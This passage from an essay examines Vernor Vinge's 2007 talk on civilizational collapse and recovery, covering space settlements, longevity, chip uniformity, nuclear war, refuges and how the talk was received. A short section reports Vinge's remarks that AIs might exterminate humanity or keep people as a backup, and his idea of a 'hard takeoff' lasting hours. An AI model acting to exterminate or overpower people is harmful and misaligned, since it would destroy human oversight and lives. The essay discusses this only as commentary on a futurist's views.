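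Supplying all of it from Earth would take 1,800 tonnes a year. The world put about 4,900 tonnes into orbit in 2025, according to the University of Cambridge's *Space cargo costs could fall more than 90% by 2040*. At the 2025 average price, just reaching low orbit would cost about $7 million per resident per year. At $300 per kilogram, it would cost about $540,000. The town could make the equipment itself, but Turyshev calculates that this would raise its average electricity use from 11.8 to 19.5 megawatts, and its factories would also need spare parts.

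Turyshev also points out that cheaper deliveries make a settlement easier to sustain but weaken its short-term reason to become independent. Vinge treated cheap launch as the way to self-sufficiency, but it might instead produce comfortable, permanent towns that rely completely on Earth.

Another obstacle is that nobody knows whether people can carry pregnancies, grow up and have healthy children of their own in low gravity. In the mouse experiments Turyshev cites, the weakest gravity that preserved certain muscle functions was 0.67 of Earth's, and Mars has only 0.38. He considers habitats supported from Earth a credible goal for the next 10 to 20 years, but writes that the completion of an independent population "cannot yet be dated."

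Elon Musk, the head of SpaceX, is more confident. According to Scientific American's *Elon Musk says SpaceX will prioritize a city on the moon*, he said in February 2026 that the company would prioritize a "self-growing city" on the Moon over Mars and could build it within a decade. But in 2016 he suggested a Mars landing by 2018, and he later moved the date to 2022. As of October 2026, NASA planned to land two astronauts on the Moon for about a week in early 2028.

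### Longer lives

Vinge's other long-term proposal was research into extending healthy life. It fitted his Golden Age scenario best, but he thought it applied to most of his scenarios. Very old people would have a stake in the far future and would also remember the distant past. He compared them to the people in early human tribes who lived to between 35 and 65 and whose experience gave the rest of the tribe an advantage. He rejected the fear that the old would deaden society, because nobody has yet met people who are very old but physically young.

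In 2012 Vinge told Costello, in *A singularity sensation*, that advice from people aged 200 or 300 would make humanity more stable and more likely to survive. He admitted that such long lives could radically disrupt society, since the old already have most of the money and would then have energy too. He also told Lightspeed that people could probably reach lifespans of a thousand years without a Singularity.

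In a Wheel of Time world, a long-lived person could outlive a 500-year cycle and remember how the last civilization built its machines. That only helps if some of these people survive the collapse. They could still die from famine or war, and those who depend on advanced medicine to stay alive might lose access to it when hospitals shut down.

### Semiconductors as a single point of failure

Settlements disperse people so that one disaster can't reach everybody. People can also harden the civilization they already have by making it less dependent on any one component. The 2007 notes are about dispersal. Vinge had argued for hardening two years earlier in his USENIX talk, where one scenario, "The Machines Stop," has computing grow exponentially and then collapse.

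Vinge doubted that software would cause a complete breakdown, as long as people kept using many different programs. Semiconductors worried him more. Manufacturers put certain identical chips in almost everything, so whatever disables one could disable them all. The obvious threat is an electromagnetic pulse, the burst of energy from a high-altitude nuclear explosion that can ruin electronics over a huge area, but he thought the uniformity was dangerous in principle. He also blamed people's tendency to happily ignore a catastrophic risk that nobody can quantify when the habit that carries it brings growing benefits.

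Uniformity is dangerous when one cause can destroy all the copies and few people can replace them, and both are true of chips. The blog post *Vernor Vinge on semiconductors as a "single point of failure"* (2006) objected that nails and lightbulbs are uniform too, and nobody worries about them. But no known event would make every nail stop working, and a blacksmith can make new ones.

Vinge wanted people to discuss such threats without assuming they must be minor just because the technology is useful. He also wanted to encourage old-fashioned hobbyists who work without semiconductors. Encouraging them wouldn't save a large number of lives, he said, "but it might save civilization." It would cost little, and someone who can build a radio from vacuum tubes has the kind of knowledge that he expected to make recovery fast.

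### War and the reach of weapons

In his 2013 essay *MADness*, Vinge connected dispersal to nuclear war, the threat he feared most. He expected nuclear war to remain the worst danger as long as people had no defense against it and were "confined to a volume smaller than the scope of our weapons." He tentatively guessed that this might last decades.

Meanwhile, Vinge wanted the public to resist any claim that mutually assured destruction is a safe strategy. He also wanted researchers to study how unintended wars begin, above all the First World War. He asked whether small countries could again draw their larger allies into war, and how the danger changes when more than two powers face each other.

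Dispersal doesn't guarantee safety, because weapons can travel wherever settlers can. A rocket that delivers cargo to Mars could also deliver a bomb, so colonies within the solar system would have months of warning and some room to hide, but could still be attacked. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* counts humanity as safe from interplanetary war only after it has spread to another star.

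### Refuges on Earth

A shelter on Earth already has air, water and normal gravity. Hanson argued for such refuges in *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction* (2007), six months after Vinge's talk. War deaths roughly follow a power law, in which the chance that a war kills more than s people is proportional to s^(−0.41). Because 0.41 is less than 1, rare giant wars account for most of the expected deaths. If the pattern holds at the extreme, and if some people are much harder to kill than others, a disaster could leave humanity just above or just below the number it needs to continue.

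Hanson put that number at about 100 people living close together, since groups of around 70 seem to have founded the populations of Polynesia and the Americas. He imagined well-stocked secret rooms deep in a mine. Because 100 people can't run an industrial society, he would fill the rooms with real hunter-gatherers and subsistence farmers and the tools they use. Modern machines would soon break down, and most books would be useless. He expected the survivors' descendants to regain today's population and productivity within about 20,000 years, and he thought the length of the delay hardly mattered.

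In *Building sanctuaries to increase civilization's resilience* (2014), the astrobiologist Jacob Haqq-Misra proposed saving knowledge as well, in a series of archives around the world with food, shelter, tools and instructions on farming, energy and education. His precedent was the Svalbard Global Seed Vault in Norway, which then held more than 700,000 seed samples. An archive on the Moon might follow, with staff who could direct the recovery or, in the worst case, repopulate Earth. *A Lunar Backup Record of Humanity* (2022) makes a similar proposal but concedes that recovery would still depend on how self-sufficient the first settlements were, or how well they worked as refuges.

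The value of stocking a library depends on how many people survive. Hanson is probably right about 100 survivors, who would be too busy finding food to use a chemistry textbook. But a disaster that killed 99 percent of humanity would leave tens of millions of people, and the textbook could save them centuries. Hanson's refuges would prevent extinction and Haqq-Misra's archives would shorten each recovery, but neither would stop civilization from collapsing again.

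### Soon enough and separate enough

A settlement can help in a disaster only if it is independent before the disaster happens. Turyshev illustrates this with a 1 percent chance, spread evenly over a century, that everyone on Earth dies. A settlement with a 90 percent chance of surviving alone would cut the risk of extinction by 0.9 percentage points if it were independent today, but by only 0.63 if it took 30 years to become independent.

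The same method can compare settlements with refuges. Suppose a refuge on Earth would work only half the time but could be ready in five years. It would cut the risk by about 0.48 points. Even if the two cost the same, the settlement would have to become independent within about 47 years to cut the risk by more. Over the next century, refuges seem like the better use of money. Over the tens of thousands of years that Vinge had in mind, a delay of a century or two matters much less, provided that civilization doesn't collapse before the settlement becomes independent.

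Settlements must also be able to fail separately. If each of five has a 10 percent chance of falling in a given century, and the failures are independent, the chance that all five fall is 1 in 100,000. Add a 1 percent chance of something that destroys them all together, and the chance of losing all five rises to just over 1 percent. Building more settlements cannot bring it below 1 percent. Turyshev lists disease, software, command systems and war among the threats that could strike Earth and its colonies together. Vinge's radio network could spread some of these, since a link that carries advice can also carry malicious code.

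Vinge's warning about chips applies even more strongly to the settlements he proposed, though he never made that connection. A colony on Mars would rely on electronics for its air as well as its factories, so if all its chips failed, its people could be left unable to breathe, whereas people on Earth would still have air. Chips are also among the hardest things for a small population to make. The colony would depend on Earth if it imported them, and could share the flaws of Earth's chips if it copied their designs.

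## How the talk was received and how its premise has fared

Most people who wrote about the talk in 2007 only summarized it, and few said much about the Wheel of Time. Centauri Dreams, a website about interstellar travel, responded the next day, focusing on self-sufficient settlements and cheaper launches and ending with Vinge's continued belief in the Singularity. It also called the Wheel "perhaps the most plausible scenario" if the Singularity doesn't happen. Vinge doesn't make so strong a claim in his notes, but Brand does in his summary. Centauri Dreams may have been giving its own opinion, so its response adds only a little support to Brand's version.

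The technology blog Next Big Future endorsed Vinge's proposals on space and longevity. KurzweilAI, the website of the futurist Ray Kurzweil, republished the notes in March 2007, and its readers mostly argued about whether the Singularity could fail. The Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) described the talk in one sentence of *Vinge* (2007), saying it covered scenarios "in which Singularities do or do not occur." That is slightly wrong, because the Singularity does not occur in any of Vinge's three scenarios.

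That August, adrianhon (2007) recommended the notes to readers of the discussion site MetaFilter in *Cyberspace, the Singularity, Belief Circles, oh my!* One reader who had listened to the talk was struck by Vinge's "utter conviction that the singularity would happen." This was unfair to what Vinge had written. *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005* (Vinge, 2005) called the Singularity "not at all a sure thing," and the 2007 notes rank it first only among non-catastrophic outcomes. He may have sounded more certain in the talk.

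Another commenter in the thread, meehawl, offered a rival account of decline in which the cause was energy. Medieval Europe and Qing China had both grown for centuries, built water and wind power on a huge scale, and reached a peak of population. Both then became unstable. A worsening climate and a pandemic struck Europe, and a worsening climate and a civil war struck China. meehawl expected something similar as fossil fuels ran short. adrianhon thought renewable energy would prevent it, but agreed that a big war or a huge pandemic would mean no Singularity. The two of them had arrived at much of Vinge's third scenario without mentioning it. (Neither historical case is a full turn of the Wheel, since both societies kept most of their technology.)

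Readers came closer to debating the Wheel in 2012, after the interview in which Vinge predicted a fast recovery. In *Zone of Thought* (2012), another MetaFilter thread, one reader supported his claim about ruins with the example of aluminum, which takes only 5 percent as much energy to recycle as to make from ore. A second worried that metal from a bombed city might stay radioactive almost forever. A third replied that this would require bombs deliberately built to contaminate, for instance with cobalt.

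The best new argument in the thread came from a reader called Jehan, who pointed out that farmers have already done the hard work of breeding good plants and animals and have spread them around the world. The Americas, for example, now have wheat, horses and apples, which they lacked before Columbus. Other readers objected that modern varieties need pesticides, fertilizer and vaccines. Jehan agreed that the delicate ones would soon die out, but thought the hardy ones would still be far better than anything the first farmers had. This argument is in one way stronger than Vinge's, because wheat reseeds itself while steel beams rust. But good crops and livestock would only help survivors return to farming, which Brown had already assumed they would do.

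The talk seems to have drawn no sustained critique. Bostrom and Arepo analyzed repeated collapse in more detail, but they were not replying to the talk. Vinge also gave critics little to dispute, since he offered no figures for how far civilization would fall or how long recovery would take.

### "About four hours"

Brand's summary includes an exchange, missing from Vinge's notes, about the future the talk set aside. Vinge said he wasn't convinced that AIs would exterminate humanity. He thought they would be wise enough to keep people as a backup, because humans are intelligences that can function "without massive connectivity." The idea resembles his proposal in *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005* to encourage hobbyists who can work without semiconductors, since both rely on people who can manage without the network as insurance against losing it.

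During the questions, Brand asked how long the dangerous period would last, when AIs would be smart enough to exterminate humanity but not yet wise enough to spare it. Vinge said it would last "about four hours."

It was probably a joke, but Vinge took very fast transitions seriously. In his September 2005 talk, he described a "hard takeoff," a passage through the Singularity that might last less than 100 hours and arrive without obvious warning. He found it very difficult to be optimistic about such a takeoff. In a later essay that Gizmodo excerpted, he imagined a successful experiment transforming the world within hours. He based this partly on how fast malicious software spreads and partly on the rise of early humans, who could change things far faster than other animals.

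Four hours is reassuring only if the machines do become wise and can't do much damage first. Four hours may be long enough for such damage, since the nuclear war in Vinge's own scenario takes only an afternoon.

### Vinge's verdict and the obituaries

Vinge told Lightspeed in 2012 that he was "very proud of that talk," partly because he thought scenario planners and science fiction writers who have an idea about the future should also work out a future in which it doesn't happen, and try to explain plausibly why. Vinge is the person most closely identified with the Singularity, so for him this meant explaining why the Singularity might not happen.

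He repeated the point that year at the Singularity Summit, where the audience had less reason to welcome it. In *Who's Afraid of First Movers?*, Vinge (2012) advised his listeners to consider many scenarios, including ones they could barely believe. Five years after the talk, he still considered the Singularity the most likely non-catastrophic outcome, and he still saw software as the weak point in his forecast. He said that by optimistic measures there might soon be enough hardware, but that nobody had a good idea of what the necessary software would look like.

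Accounts of Vinge's life give the talk little attention. Sandomir's (2024) New York Times obituary, *Vernor Vinge, innovative science fiction novelist, dies at 79*, covers the Singularity, the novels and Vinge's early vision of cyberspace, but not the Long Now lecture. Sandomir notes that Vinge's 1993 forecast of superhuman intelligence within thirty years had not come true.

The philosopher Max More, in *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, wrote that the near-future world of the novel *Rainbows End* "is very nearly here." In the 2007 notes, Vinge suggested the novel might illustrate one of the trends behind the Golden Age, in which people with hope, information and communication quickly start behaving more wisely than their elites. If More is right about the technology, it's still much less clear that people have begun to behave this way.

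### Checking the symptoms

In his USENIX talk, Vinge had advised people to work out several credible scenarios and watch for symptoms of each, rather than bet on a single grand projection. Sterling looked for such symptoms in a short essay for Edge (2013) and concluded that the Singularity was "just not happening." He argued that hardware wasn't accelerating out of control, machines were no closer to self-awareness than in the 1960s, and nobody who mattered had any reason to build a superhuman mind. In his view, the world was getting what Vinge had predicted for a future without a Singularity, a "glut of technical riches never properly absorbed."

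That reading was defensible in 2013 but no longer is in 2026. Most of the symptoms Vinge listed for the Age of Failed Dreams are also absent.

His list began with software creation remaining "the province of software engineering." Vinge's USENIX talk helps explain the phrase, because there he treated "the end of software engineering" as a sign that the Singularity was near. He expected engineers to keep the projects they could specify and plan. But people would also want enormous systems that they could describe only vaguely, confident that they would recognize success. Vinge expected programmers to produce such software by methods closer to evolution, or to training and teaching.

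This fairly describes how developers make large language models. They choose a design and a training process, and the models' abilities emerge from training without anyone programming them directly. These models now write most of the code at the leading AI laboratories. Software engineering hasn't ended, because people still decide what to build and are responsible for the result, but it is no longer the only way to make software. Vinge also asked whether anyone should trust life-critical applications to software made this way, which is still an open question.

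The Age of Failed Dreams had as its central premise that software would fail to keep up with hardware. In AI, software has improved along with hardware. Better algorithms let developers get more out of the same chips, and account for a substantial part of the recent growth in what models can do.

Vinge's chain of events requires demand for faster machines to fall, and it hasn't. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each year has grown rapidly in the 2020s. Part of that growth comes from selling more chips rather than making better ones, so it doesn't show that Moore's Law still holds.

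### Old code and new failures

Vinge's skepticism about rewriting a century of bad software ("Yeah, right") has held up better. Banks and government agencies still run programs written decades ago in COBOL, a language designed in 1959, because replacing them is expensive and risky. Proving mathematically that a program meets its specification has been even more expensive. It took about 20 person-years to verify seL4, an operating system core with fewer than 10,000 lines of code. AI models can now write proofs that a computer checks, which should make verification cheaper.

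In 2005 Vinge guessed that mathematical proof would remain possible only for "extremely-constrained applications." AI may widen that range, but a proof covers only the properties that somebody has stated. A proof that a program can't crash with a memory error, for instance, doesn't show that the program is well designed or does what its users want. Making old code safer in this way also doesn't replace it with something clean and rational.

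Large systems also still fail. In January 2023 the system that sends safety notices to pilots broke down, and the Federal Aviation Administration halted departures across the United States for part of a morning. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, disrupting airlines, banks and hospitals around the world.

Air traffic control was one of Vinge's examples, but he had in mind projects that never worked and automation that caused collisions. Both 2023 outages hit systems that people already depended on, and the aircraft stayed on the ground. The outages better fit his remark in the USENIX talk that "enormous service disruptions are out there in our future," which he made while discussing a world that relies too heavily on computers that work.

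Software progress could even add to the trouble. If AI finds flaws faster, organizations will have to patch them faster, and a hurried patch can itself cause an outage. The Age of Failed Dreams wouldn't have this problem, because its software never gets good enough to find flaws so quickly.

This doesn't mean the Singularity has happened. No machine yet surpasses people in every intellectual and creative respect, though Vinge's original window for the Singularity runs until 2030. Progress could also stall for a reason he didn't list. But the particular failure he described in 2007 should be well under way by now, and it isn't.

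### Collapse without failed software

Vinge needed software to fail only so that he could leave the Singularity out of the discussion. An asteroid or a pandemic could bring down civilization however well software progressed. In his September 2005 talk, Vinge had listed two separate possibilities, that software might hold the Singularity back or that a catastrophe might happen first.

Better software might even make one of those catastrophes, nuclear war, more likely. In his 2013 essay on the subject, Vinge pointed out that deterrence relies on complex automation that acts faster than any human could respond. He worried about "Breakers," vandals who can do more damage than "Makers" can easily repair, but nuclear planning frightened him more because it sets hundreds of thousands of the most capable Makers to work on mutual destruction. Success at programming gives better tools both to those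 Makers and to everyone trying to prevent a war. Vinge thought that humanity "plus its automation" could foresee and counter a great many calamities, but nobody knows whether better software will do more to prevent nuclear war or to cause it.

So the first collapse is still possible, but the later ones have become harder to believe in. If minds were too difficult to program, as in the Age of Failed Dreams, every rebuilt civilization would run into the same barrier, and the cycle could continue for as long as the disasters did. But if minds can be programmed, every civilization that regains advanced computers gets another chance at a Singularity, and the cycle continues only if each one falls before reaching it.

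If a civilization needs a century to get from its first computers to a Singularity, and its risk of collapse is 1 percent a year, it has a 63 percent chance of collapsing first. The chance that ten civilizations in a row collapse first is about 1 percent. If the risk is 0.1 percent a year, the chance of collapsing first is a little under 10 percent for one civilization and below 1 percent for two in a row.

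A century may be too long an estimate for the later cycles. Vinge expected survivors to rebuild quickly because they would know what was possible. Survivors of a collapse in the 2020s would know that trained networks can write programs and prove theorems. His software dumpster divers might find the research papers, or even a working model, and skip decades of false starts.

They would still need advanced chips to run it, and a society short of fuel and metal might rebuild its railways but never manage to make such chips. That world could collapse and recover repeatedly for a very long time without approaching a Singularity. The obstacle would be hardware, which Vinge had expected to be the easier half of the problem.
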